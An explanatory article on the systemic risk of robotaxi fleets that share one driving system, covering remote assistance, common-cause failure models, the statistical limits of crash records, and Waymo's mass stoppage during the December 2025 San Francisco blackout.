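# Systemic risk from one AI model controlling a fleet of autonomous vehicles

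## What does it mean for one AI model to drive many vehicles?

A robotaxi is a driverless car that carries paying passengers on demand. Companies tested self-driving cars on public roads through the 2010s with a "safety driver" behind the wheel. Some removed the safety driver near the end of the decade, and commercial services followed. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet, dominates the business in the United States. Its competitors include Amazon's Zoox, Tesla, and the Chinese companies Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai.

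The law professors Smith and Wansley explain in *Regulating Robotaxis* that every robotaxi a company runs carries a copy of the same driving system, with the same kinds of sensors and computers and the same software. In a sense, the whole fleet, meaning all the driverless vehicles that one operator runs with the same driving system and remote services, has one driver. If the software is prone to misreading a row of traffic cones, every car that runs it can make that mistake, whereas a person who misreads the cones makes it in only one car. This is the root of the concern about systemic risk, the risk that many vehicles fail together and disrupt a whole city or transport system.

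That concern is separate from the usual question of whether robotaxis crash less than people do. Waymo's researchers have found that its cars have significantly fewer crashes with injuries or airbag deployments than conventional cars do in comparable conditions. Smith and Wansley point out that the data are self-reported and the human baselines can be disputed, but they accept the direction of the result for routine driving. Even a low crash rate per mile gives little information about whether a thousand cars could fail in the same hour. That risk depends on what the cars share, and "one AI model" can mean several things.

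### Levels, limits and safe stops

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from 0 to 5. At level 2, the software steers and manages speed while a human watches the road the whole time. At level 3, the software drives, but a human must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 system does all the driving under certain conditions and doesn't need anyone in the car to take over. Level 5 would do the same everywhere, but no one has built it. Robotaxis with nobody at the wheel are level 4.

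Product names don't reliably indicate these levels. Tesla sells a feature called "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" that requires an attentive driver at all times. Smith and Wansley wrote in early 2026 that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin generally still carried an employee who could intervene.

A level 4 system drives itself only within its operational design domain, the places, roads, weather and other conditions in which engineers designed it to operate. Most American systems work only inside digital boundaries around parts of a few warm-weather cities, though robotaxis also operate in Beijing, where it snows. An operator can also withdraw its cars from some roads at short notice. Scripps News reported that in November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing, among other incidents, three Waymo cars that entered an active construction zone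 on US Route 101. Waymo then paused freeway rides everywhere it offered them, in five operating areas across four states.

A level 4 car that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, a stable state such as being parked at the roadside. Several companies told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, for its 2026 report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, that their vehicles typically do this by pulling over when the link to remote staff fails or becomes too slow. Similarly, if one of Aurora's driverless trucks gets no reply to a request for help, it carries out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). The senator's staff object that this assumes the vehicle can get off the road without help. The objection is fair, since some cars stop where they are and stay there until a crew comes to drive them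 away. The term "minimal risk" is also misleading for a fleet, because engineers minimise the risk around one vehicle, and a stop that is sensible for one car may be a poor choice for three hundred cars at once.

### One trip, layer by layer

When someone in San Francisco orders a ride from Waymo, the order goes to the backend (the operator's remote computers), which picks a car and sends it the trip. This step needs a network connection. In early 2026 it also needed a second company in Atlanta and Austin, where riders could hail a Waymo only through Uber's app.

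Once the car is moving, the urgent work happens on board. Cameras read signs and the colours of traffic lights. Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, gives the three-dimensional shape of the scene, and radar tracks speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. The driving system combines this data with a detailed map prepared in advance. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the map as a "prior", an extra input that works like memory. Because the map already contains the street's permanent features, the onboard computer can focus on whatever is new, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign. The car needs a connection to update the map but not to use it. Developers differ in the sensors and maps they use. Tesla relies on cameras alone, and the British company Wayve works with a comparatively basic map.

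The software uses these inputs to identify what surrounds the car, predict what everyone else will do and choose a path. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a network with a fast part and a slow part. The fast part fuses the sensor data into objects and their properties for immediate reactions. The slow part is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text together, which handles rare scenes that call for general knowledge. Waymo's example is a burning vehicle ahead. Turning around or taking another street is the sensible choice, even if the lane beside the vehicle is physically clear. A decoder uses the results of both parts to produce a trajectory, the exact path for the car to follow over the next moments. A validation layer independent of the network then checks the trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and can block it.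 This layer, like everything else on board, is the same in every car.

Suppose the car reaches a construction site where the cones stand in an odd pattern. The driving system may send a request to remote assistance, human staff who answer a vehicle's questions or suggest a path from a distance. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes this case, in which a staff member looks at live camera feeds and a 3D picture of the scene and confirms which lane the cones close. In harder cases, the staff member can name a lane or propose a whole path. The driving system keeps working while it waits, treats the answer as one more input, and may reject it.

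It is hard to tell how much the cars depend on this help, because all seven companies that Senator Markey questioned refused to disclose how often their staff intervene. In late 2023, one company's robotaxis needed assistance every four to five miles. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or about one for every 43 cars. This ratio can work only if few cars request help at the same moment. The software can reject an agent's advice, but it can also follow bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent.

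Companies also differ in how much control they give remote staff. Aurora designed its trucks so that nobody can steer, brake or accelerate them remotely. Waymo's agents give advice, but The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that one team, based in the United States, can move a stopped vehicle. Tesla's staff can take over and drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour. The newsletter Changing Lanes reports that Baidu's Apollo Go and WeRide go further and use operators who can drive the vehicles remotely, though the details are unclear.

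The last layer operates after the trip. The car's records go back to the developer, whose engineers look for poor driving, retrain the software, test it in simulation and send it to the cars wirelessly as an over-the-air update. Developers can correct driving faults this way much faster than people can change their habits. In early 2026, after federal investigators began examining Waymo cars that had driven improperly near stopped school buses in Austin, co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said that a software release had already addressed the problem. She admitted, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Co-CEO Outlines Path to 1 Million Weekly Trips in 2026* (2026), that the patch was not a total fix because every encounter with a bus is different. An update can also spread new errors to the fleet. According to Smith and Wansley, a developer that finds a danger in its software can update at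 once and risk a new problem, suspend or limit the service, run the cars in a reduced mode, or do nothing and hope no harm results.

A car that loses its connection mid-trip can still see, steer and brake, but it can't receive new trips, human advice, or map and software updates. The car handles these driving tasks itself partly because communication takes time. The median one-way delay between a Waymo car and its remote staff is about 150 milliseconds for American centres and 250 for those abroad. If the reply takes as long as the request, a car at 30 miles an hour travels four to seven metres during the exchange, not counting the time staff need to look at a screen and respond.

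### Four things that "one model" can mean

The simplest arrangement puts an identical copy of a network in each vehicle. All robotaxi fleets work roughly like this in 2026, though a company may run several vehicle types, sensor generations and software versions at the same time. Waymo's fleet has consisted mainly of Jaguar cars with its fifth-generation equipment, and the company is adding vans built by the Chinese firm Zeekr with sixth-generation equipment. The copies drive without communicating with one another, and they behave alike because they contain the same trained parameters.

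In the second arrangement, smaller onboard networks are derived from one general model, a large trained network that serves many driving tasks, places or vehicle types. Waymo says it first trains a very large network, the Waymo Foundation Model, and adapts it into "teacher" models for particular jobs. The teachers are too big to run in a car in real time, so Waymo trains smaller "student" networks to reproduce their behaviour, a technique called distillation, and puts the students in the cars. Vehicles that carry different students could still inherit the same gap in knowledge from a common teacher.

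The foundation model behind Waymo's driving software also underlies the simulator in which Waymo tests that software and the "Critic", an automated judge of driving quality. Waymo warns that without a discerning critic, the driving software risks "grading its own homework". The shared foundation model is a reason to ask how independent the tests are. The Critic can still catch the driving software's errors, since engineers train the two for different tasks and road data provide an outside check.

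Unlike Waymo, Wayve trains a single foundation model for the entire driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. Wayve argues that such a network adapts more easily to new cities. Tesla has moved in the same direction. In its pure form this is "end-to-end" driving, in which sensor data go into one network and steering commands come out. Waymo's head of onboard software, Srikanth Thirumalai, told Axios, for *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), that relying on a single end-to-end system introduces risks, because even the best models still hallucinate and a car on the road has no refresh button. He was speaking of his competitors, which is a reason to discount his claim somewhat. Waymo's approach is also closer to theirs than his argument suggests, since Waymo too has replaced many small specialised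 modules with fewer, larger networks.

Vision-language-action models are part of this shift. A vision-language model takes in images and text and produces text. A vision-language-action model also produces movements, so one network can connect camera images, written instructions or reasoning, and the vehicle's next action. A language model builds a sentence by predicting one fragment after another from a fixed vocabulary. Engineers can likewise divide a car's path into short pieces of motion, give each piece an entry in a vocabulary, and train a network to predict the next piece. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving*, a 2025 set of Waymo slides by Vanhoucke, describes the company's forecasting model MotionLM in these terms, with trajectories as sentences in a new language. General knowledge from text and pictures can help in scenes that no driving log contains. But Waymo finds that vision-language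 models are too slow for real-time control and weak at judging space on their own, so it uses them for hints while faster networks handle the immediate driving.

Third, separate vehicles may depend on one backend, as they do in every large robotaxi service, whatever neural network runs in the cars. Two fleets with different driving software would stop taking passengers at the same time if their shared booking service failed.

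In the fourth arrangement, a single central controller steers all the cars, which is what the phrase "one AI controlling a fleet" most readily suggests. None of the developers discussed here describes such a system, and the delays above would make it a bad way to drive. Remote driving at Baidu or Tesla comes closest, but there a human operator handles an individual car. Ordinary services do have a weaker kind of central control. The backend already determines where hundreds of cars go and which of them wait, and it can quickly give them all new instructions, but it does not steer them.

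Waymo's fleet combines the first three arrangements. Its cars run near-identical software derived from one general model, and they all rely on the same remote services.

### How many vehicles, and how few operators

Waymo had 3,000 vehicles in February 2026. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) reports that by October it had around 4,000 to 4,500 and operated in 15 American metropolitan areas, although the November report from Scripps News, using the company's own information, counted 13. Growth may soon be much faster. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) relays a report by the news site Semafor, based on unnamed people familiar with the plans, that the company wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later.

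The national total matters less to a city than the number of cars on its own streets. Waymo does not publish those counts. Bloomberg estimated them in September 2026, and Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, reproduces the estimates, of which these are the largest:

| Metropolitan area | Waymo vehicles | Service area (km²) |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | over 1,200 | over 860 |
| Los Angeles | over 900 | over 310 |
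| Phoenix | over 500 | over 900 |
| Austin | over 300 | over 390 |
| Atlanta | over 200 | over 260 |
| Miami | over 200 | 260 |
| Nashville | over 100 | 155 |
| Dallas | 100 | 130 |

San Francisco and Los Angeles together have more than half of the vehicles in the table. On these figures, Los Angeles has about twice as many cars per square kilometre as San Francisco, because its service area is much smaller.

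Smith and Wansley expect a few companies to dominate the robotaxi market, for two reasons. The first is that the largest cost of the business is developing a driving system that is safe enough, and the major companies have each spent billions on it. A company that has such a system can add another thousand cars, or expand to a similar city, for far less than a newcomer would need to start from nothing. The second reason is a network effect. A service with many riders can usually find the next passenger close to where it drops off the last one, so its cars spend less time empty. There is plenty of room for this improvement, since even in dense San Francisco, Waymo's cars run without a passenger over 40 percent of the time. Uber and Lyft, subject to similar forces, have formed a duopoly in most American cities. By late 2025, Waymo already had 22 percent of the app-hailed trips that began and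 ended within San Francisco.

Some factors work against concentration. Each new city requires mapping, depots and enough remote staff, so even a large operator must spend money to expand. Companies could also compete on price. Baidu says it builds a complete robotaxi for under $30,000, while the equipment on a Waymo can cost as much as $100,000. Semafor's *Robotaxi firms eye global expansion* (2026) names WeRide and Pony.ai as serious competitors abroad. The case for concentration is strongest within a single city, where the network effect operates, and weaker for the world as a whole.

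Systemic risk depends more on the number of independent driving systems than on the number of brands. Waymo has suggested it might license its system to other companies, and Tesla has floated selling automated cars to individuals who would then rent them out through its network. Either plan could leave many owners' vehicles running one company's software. Smith and Wansley see a safety argument for competition, because engineers may one day combine systems that different companies developed independently, so that one backs up another.

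### Three ways for a fleet to fail together

Vehicles can stop together even if each one is working as its engineers intended. This can happen when they lose something they all need, such as the backend or the mobile network, or when a citywide event triggers the same cautious response in all of them. Robotaxis stopped in this way in San Francisco and Wuhan. The direct harm is obstruction, which grows with the number of cars in one place.

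Vehicles can keep driving but make the same mistake. The cause is a shared fault, a defect or dependency present in every vehicle of the fleet, whether or not it has yet caused harm. The mistakes need not happen at the same time. California's regulator complained of "recurrent incursions" by Waymo cars into construction zones, a pattern that one weakness can produce when different cars meet similar situations on different days. Engineers classify many joint stops and repeated mistakes as common-cause failures, in which one event or defect, rather than coincidence, makes several things fail.

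Vehicles can also coordinate their actions toward a common goal, such as blocking every bridge into a city or converging on one address. Identical software is not enough for this. If a thousand copies of a network share a flaw, each copy still responds to the street in front of it, and the flaw gives it no information about where the others are. Coordination requires a goal and a means of matching the cars' actions to it, either a channel that reaches many cars, such as the backend, or a plan that every copy already has. An attacker might supply both the goal and the means. Whether the model itself could do so depends on what the network in the car can represent and what it can send and receive.

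## Why can identical vehicles fail at the same time?

Vehicles with the same flaw can fail together if the trigger reaches all of them at once, as a backend outage would. Otherwise, they may fail on different days, as each one encounters the trigger.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, requires the failures to occur within a specified time and divides their shared cause into a root cause, which explains why an item failed, and a coupling factor, which explains why several did. For example, if a power cut turns off a city's traffic lights and a fleet of robotaxis stops at the junctions, the power cut is the root cause and the fleet's shared rule for dark lights is the coupling factor.

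The failures need not happen at the same instant. In Rausand's example, a room becomes humid, which makes every gas detector in it more likely to fail, but a long time may pass between one failure and the next. For safety equipment, engineers often count failures that fall within one inspection interval, because nobody knows that the first detector has failed until the next inspection. For a robotaxi fleet, the nearest equivalent to this interval is the time the operator needs to notice a fault and either correct it or withdraw the cars.

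In a cascade, unlike a common-cause failure, one component's failure puts extra load on its neighbours and makes them fail in turn. For example, a robotaxi that stops in a narrow street and traps the two cars behind it has started a cascade, even if those cars run different software. A common-cause failure can start many cascades at once.

### What the vehicles share

Rausand advises engineers to find coupling factors by looking for similarities, such as the same hardware, software, procedures, maintenance staff or location. A robotaxi fleet has nearly all of these, because uniformity makes it cheap to expand. These shared features differ in how far and how quickly a failure can spread through them.

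| What the vehicles share | Vehicles that one failure can reach | When they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Code and trained weights (the numbers a network learns in training) | All that run the same version | When each meets the triggering situation |
| Software update | All that have installed it | At any time after installation |
| Map | Those that pass the faulty place, or all if the whole file is bad | On reaching the place, or on loading the file |
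| Backend | One operator's vehicles, possibly in every city | Almost together |
| Mobile network | Any operator's vehicles that depend on it in the affected area | Almost together |
| External event, such as a power cut or flood | Those in the area whose software handles the event badly | Within the same few hours |

Phil Koopman, an engineer who specialises in automated vehicle safety, applied the idea to cars in *Cyber-Hurricanes and Automotive Software* (2024), shortly after a faulty CrowdStrike update disabled computers around the world. Some of his examples are ordinary defects, such as a botched update or a hardware flaw that a rare circumstance activates in every car. Others involve remote services. For instance, if cars had to check with a cloud service that their drivers were sober, a failure of that service could prevent all of them from starting.

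In two of Koopman's examples, the dark traffic lights and a wildfire, no component breaks. In the wildfire example, people who have given up their own cars need robotaxis to escape, but the developer has programmed the cars never to take a road surrounded by flames. The engineers did not foresee the situation, so every car has the same gap in its programming. A spare computer in each car would not help, because it would follow the same rule.

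Koopman compares these events to hurricanes, which rarely hit any one town but damage most of its houses when they do. He argues that rarity is a poor reason to ignore an event that affects every vehicle when it occurs, though companies tend to dismiss such events as edge cases.

### The beta-factor model

The nuclear industry developed much of the mathematics for common-cause failure. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, traces the first guideline to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975. Nuclear engineers cared about the problem because a single cause can disable both a component and its backup. If two pumps each fail with probability 1 in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail with probability 1 in a million. If a tenth of each pump's failures come from a cause that stops both, the probability that both fail is about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

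That calculation uses the beta-factor model, the simplest and most common one available. In this model, p is the total probability that one unit fails in a given period, and β is the fraction of p that comes from causes common to the group, which ReliaSoft's *The Parametric Models for Common Cause Failure Analysis* treats as constant. A unit therefore fails from a shared cause with probability βp and from a cause of its own with probability (1−β)p.

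Suppose a fleet has 1,000 vehicles, each with probability 0.001 of failing on any day, for example by stopping in traffic until a crew arrives. These numbers are invented for illustration.

If the failures are independent, about one vehicle fails a day, though some days have none and some have three or four. The chance that exactly 100 fail on the same day is about 3 in 10^161, which is effectively zero.

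If β is 0.1, each vehicle still fails with a total probability of 0.001 a day, and the expected number of failures a day is still one. But 0.0001 of that 0.001 comes from an event that stops all 1,000 vehicles at once, which happens on average once in 10,000 days, or about 27 years. On all other days the fleet averages 0.9 failures, slightly fewer than before.

The model has a serious limitation for fleets. As PTC's *Common Cause Failure Models* explains, it covers only the failure of single units and the failure of the entire group. Real shared causes often affect only some of the vehicles, perhaps those in one district or with a certain update installed. Engineers can instead use a "shock" model, in which a shared event gives each unit some chance of failing. Suppose an event happens once in 1,000 days and stops each vehicle with probability 0.1. The contribution to p is still 0.0001, but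 the city loses about 100 vehicles roughly every three years instead of 1,000 vehicles every 27 years. Someone who knew only p and β could not tell these two patterns apart.

Carrying β over from one version of a system to the next is also a mistake. If engineers remove nine tenths of the independent failures in the example and none of the shared ones, p falls from 0.001 to 0.00019 and β rises from 0.1 to about 0.53. The fleet is then much more reliable from day to day, but the whole fleet still stops about once in 27 years.

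### Why a larger fleet does not average the risk away

An insurer with many independent customers can predict its yearly losses well, because good and bad luck roughly cancel out. The same would be true of a large fleet if its failures were independent. The variance of the failed share, which measures how far the fraction of failed vehicles tends to stray from its average, shows what changes when they are not. For N vehicles it is

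p(1−p)[1/N + (1−1/N)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures of any two vehicles. It is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. In the formula, each of the N vehicles contributes its own variance, p(1−p), and each of the N(N−1) ordered pairs contributes a covariance, ρp(1−p). Dividing the sum by N² gives the variance of the share of vehicles that fail. As N grows, the 1/N term approaches zero, but the rest approaches ρp(1−p).

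When p is small in the beta-factor model, ρ is almost equal to β, because two given vehicles rarely fail on the same day except from a shared cause. The next table uses p = 0.001 and gives the standard deviation of the failed share, which is the square root of the variance. The largest fleet in the table is the size Waymo reportedly wants to reach by the end of 2027.

| Vehicles in the fleet | Standard deviation if failures are independent | Standard deviation if ρ = 0.1 |
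|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.32% | 1.04% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% | 1.00% |
| 20,000 | 0.02% | 1.00% |

For a fleet of 20,000 vehicles, the standard deviation of daily failures is four or five if vehicles fail independently and 200 if their failures are correlated. Even 200 understates the risk, because the correlated fleet has around 18 failures on almost every day and 20,000 on a very rare day.

In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve prove a related result about the worst days. They study groups of AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) that share one foundation model. They focus on finance, but they wrote the mathematics for any population of agents. The paper is preliminary and gives their personal views.

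In this model, the harm from agent k is L = aJ + ξ. J is a shared shock, which has size M with probability p_sys and is zero otherwise. The factor a measures the agent's exposure to the shock, and its average across the group approaches 1. The agent's own bad luck, ξ, is independent of the shock and of every other agent's luck. It has the same distribution for all agents, with mean μ and finite variance.

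They then ask about the expected shortfall, the average harm per agent in the worst fraction 1−τ of cases. If p_sys is no larger than 1−τ, the expected shortfall approaches the following limit as the number of agents grows:

M × p_sys/(1−τ) + μ

The ordinary average harm is only M × p_sys + μ. The proof uses the law of large numbers. In a large group, the harm from individual luck averages out to μ, but the shock does not average out because every agent receives the same one. Without a shared shock, the worst cases in a very large group would look just like the average.

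In the illustrative fleet, M is 1 for a failed vehicle, p_sys is 0.0001 and μ is 0.0009. For the worst day in every thousand, the limit is then about 0.10. This means that an average of 10% of the fleet fails on those days, compared with 0.1% on an average day, and adding vehicles does not lower the 10% figure.

Nagaraj and Lee apply the theorem directly to a bad update of a shared model. This works only if the update affects the whole group with a fixed probability, whatever defences the operator has built. The assumption fails if the operator first sends each update to a few cars, because the operator may then find a fault before most of the fleet is exposed.

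Nagaraj and Lee present their theorem as the counterpart of a known result about loan portfolios, in which a recession hurts all borrowers at once. They assume the shared shock, so they haven't shown that any real fleet has one of a given size, and they describe their numerical values as illustrative. They do show that an operator cannot escape such a shock by adding more identical vehicles. It has to make the shock rarer or smaller, or expose fewer vehicles to it.

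Nagaraj and Lee also prove that agents with entirely different models can fail together if they respond to one another more strongly under stress, so using different software does not fully remove the risk. Two companies' cars might react to each other this way on the same blocked street.

### What a low crash rate can and cannot show

The best evidence that robotaxis are safe comes from Waymo's crash data. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five metropolitan areas. It compares its rates with those of human drivers in the same places:

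| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

Waymo counts its own crashes, regardless of fault, using the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. The figures for human drivers come from police reports in the same counties. Waymo leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of them are never reported to police. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent rather than 82. Waymo does not make this correction for crashes that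 cause serious injuries or deploy airbags. The methods have passed peer review, and other researchers can download the data.

Outside researchers have also found a benefit, but it is smaller and less consistent across markets. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety analysed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). Across four markets, Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers, but in Austin it had more. Waymo's own figures for Austin show 84 percent fewer injury crashes. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different periods and the institute's measure includes crashes without injuries.

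Critics question how broadly the figures apply. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to other safety engineers, Koopman (2025) adds that companies have an incentive to choose a human baseline that makes their cars look safer. Waymo's baseline, for example, includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the change from present conditions and that nobody has good mileage data for sober drivers alone. A study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re partly addresses the concern about old cars. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the latest generation of human-driven vehicles.

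Koopman's objection about software is harder to answer. He argues that every update may invalidate experience gathered with earlier versions. Waymo combines the crashes of all its releases. It says this is normal practice in vehicle safety research, and that splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a reliable result. Both points are reasonable, but although pooling gives a good estimate of how Waymo has performed so far, it offers little assurance about the next release.

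The other gap is fatal crashes, which Waymo acknowledges it hasn't driven far enough to compare. In the Center for Auto Safety's *Start your own robo-taxi company with Phil Koopman*, Koopman said this would take about a billion miles, and his host replied that constant software changes must raise that number.

The evidence still suggests that Waymo's cars cause much less injury per mile in the places where they drive. But a rate per mile is an average, so it doesn't limit the risk of a joint failure. In the example of 1,000 vehicles, the average was one failure a day both with and without the shared cause. The fleet would have about a 69 percent chance of going ten years without the event that stops all 1,000 vehicles. During those years, an analyst would see an average of 0.9 failures a day and have no reason to suspect a shared cause.

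The comparison also covers only collisions. It includes crashes in which another driver hits a stopped Waymo car, but if 300 cars block junctions for an hour and nobody hits them, the crash rate doesn't change. More broadly, Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls a reduction in net harm only a starting point.

### How much an uneventful record proves

Estimating the risk of a fleet-wide event requires counting how long the fleet as a whole has operated. A thousand cars accumulate 365,000 vehicle-days in a year, but only one fleet-year. Adding cars therefore provides hardly any more evidence about events that would affect the whole fleet, although it does provide more evidence about ordinary crashes.

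If a fleet runs for n years without a fleet-wide disaster, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of such disasters is about 3/n a year. Statisticians call this the "rule of three." At an average rate of r disasters a year, the chance of seeing none in n years is e^(−rn), which falls to 5 percent when rn is about 3.

After five fleet-years without a disaster, the bound is 0.6 disasters a year, or one every 20 months. After ten, it is 0.3 a year. Ruling out anything more frequent than the example's once-in-27-years event, at the same level of confidence, would take about 82 fleet-years without a disaster, which is far longer than any robotaxi service has existed.

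The 95 percent confidence level means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would have had at most a 5 percent chance of occurring. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that this is different from a 95 percent probability that the true rate lies below the bound. A bound of 0.6 a year therefore doesn't mean that a disaster is likely, because it shows only that five years without a disaster are too few to rule out rates up to 0.6 a year at that confidence level.

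The rule also requires a constant risk, which software updates undermine, and independent periods. Salako and Zhao (2022) examine the independence condition in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. A sudden change in driving conditions can cause a string of mistakes, so a car's failures may cluster, as may its successes. Salako and Zhao found that an assessor who suspects clustering can sometimes be less confident in a car's reliability after a perfect record than after a record with a few failures. One possible explanation is that a perfect record might be one long lucky run, whereas isolated failures are evidence against clustering.

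Each city can be counted as a separate fleet-year when the cause of failure is local, such as a power cut, because ten cities in a year provide ten chances to observe the response. A bad update that goes to every city provides only one chance, so the cities should then be counted together. Combining the records of different companies is also questionable, since Waymo's years without such failures are weak evidence about the software in a Baidu car.

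Engineers have known for decades that testing alone cannot demonstrate extreme reliability. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, points out that aerospace researchers published such results almost a quarter of a century before a well-known 2016 paper on autonomous vehicles. Assessors therefore need other evidence as well. Zhao and colleagues show how to combine road experience with prior confidence in, for example, a simple safety system that engineers have verified separately. To avoid hidden optimism, they use the most pessimistic starting assumptions that fit what the assessor can justify. For a fleet, the relevant prior evidence would concern the shared parts, such as whether cars still behave safely without the backend.

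The rule of three applies only to events that have never occurred, such as an entire fleet making the same deadly mistake within an hour. It doesn't apply to vehicles in the same fleet stopping together, because that has already happened. A single event in n fleet-years raises the 95 percent upper bound on the yearly rate per fleet from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

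## What happened when robotaxi fleets stopped together?

The first widely reported case involved Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors owned and has since closed. On the night of 28 June 2022, a group of its driverless cars stopped near a junction in San Francisco and blocked the street for about two hours, until employees came to move them. Wired magazine reported the next month that nearly 60 Cruise cars across the city had lost contact with a company server within 90 minutes. City officials documented dozens of cases before August 2023 in which driverless cars stopped unexpectedly and held up traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. The stoppages of 2025 and 2026 involved larger fleets and are much better documented.

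### The San Francisco blackout of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a power failure that included a fire at a PG&E substation blacked out nearly a third of San Francisco. Traffic lights failed, and the city advised people to stay at home. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in the city at the time, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo (2026) told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi passenger services, that 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point between noon and 11 p.m.

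Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. In some cases a car also sends remote staff a request to confirm that it can go, and it waits until someone answers. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a post from the days after the blackout, describes these checks as a precaution from the company's early deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but confirmation requests spiked and staff could not answer them promptly.

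San Francisco gave its own account two weeks after Waymo's filing, in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the transport agency wrote with the police, fire and emergency departments. The two accounts fit together as follows:

| Time | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| From 12:00 p.m. | Some traffic lights go dark, and Waymo's cars cope without notable trouble | Waymo |
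| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew at the burning substation finds a Waymo car blocking traffic and has to move it | City |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power | Waymo |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise far above their usual volume | Waymo |
| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes | City |
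| 5:43 p.m. | A dispatcher calls Waymo about a car that blocks a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later | City |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service | Waymo |
| 6:00 to 8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars | City |

Most of the reports came after Waymo had stopped selling rides. A suspension prevents new trips but leaves cars already on the road. According to The Voice of San Francisco, Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, told city supervisors that the company did not cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. Cars returning to a depot could also reach more junctions where the traffic lights were out and send further requests for help.

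Waymo logged 1,593 stops in the affected area during those 11 hours. The commission defines these as stops of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. The 829 cars averaged almost two stops each. Some accounts have misreported the number of stops as the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) refers to more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, which is more than Waymo had in the city. Waymo says that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that its automatic count may include cars that didn't need help.

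More than 96 percent of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Crews had to retrieve the others, about 62 according to Waymo, though some of these were already parked out of the way. Waymo has not published how long the stops lasted or where they occurred. A car that waits two and a half minutes in a side street counts the same as one that blocks a main road for an hour, so the number of stops is a poor measure of the disruption.

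### The effect on emergency services and buses

San Francisco identified 42 separate incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned more than one car. In seven incidents, stopped Waymo cars blocked the city's public transport vehicles, one of them for 41 minutes.

The city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times between about 3 p.m. and 8 p.m. They spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold, and one person was on the line for 53 minutes. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually contacted Waymo's management himself. The hotline had also failed before the blackout, during another emergency on 8 June 2025. Dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response, and the problem ended only after the mayor sent a text message.

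These figures probably understate the harm, because city staff had more urgent work than recording what robotaxis did. Waymo knew of two cases in which first responders had moved its cars, but city records show at least four. The blackout also caused disruption of its own. Emergency calls rose by about 40 percent that day, and the large majority had nothing to do with driverless cars. SFMTA acknowledges that it is hard to separate the effects of the stranded cars from those of the outage. The delayed ambulance is the clearest case, because the city knows what blocked it and how long the delay lasted, although it did not report how the patient fared.

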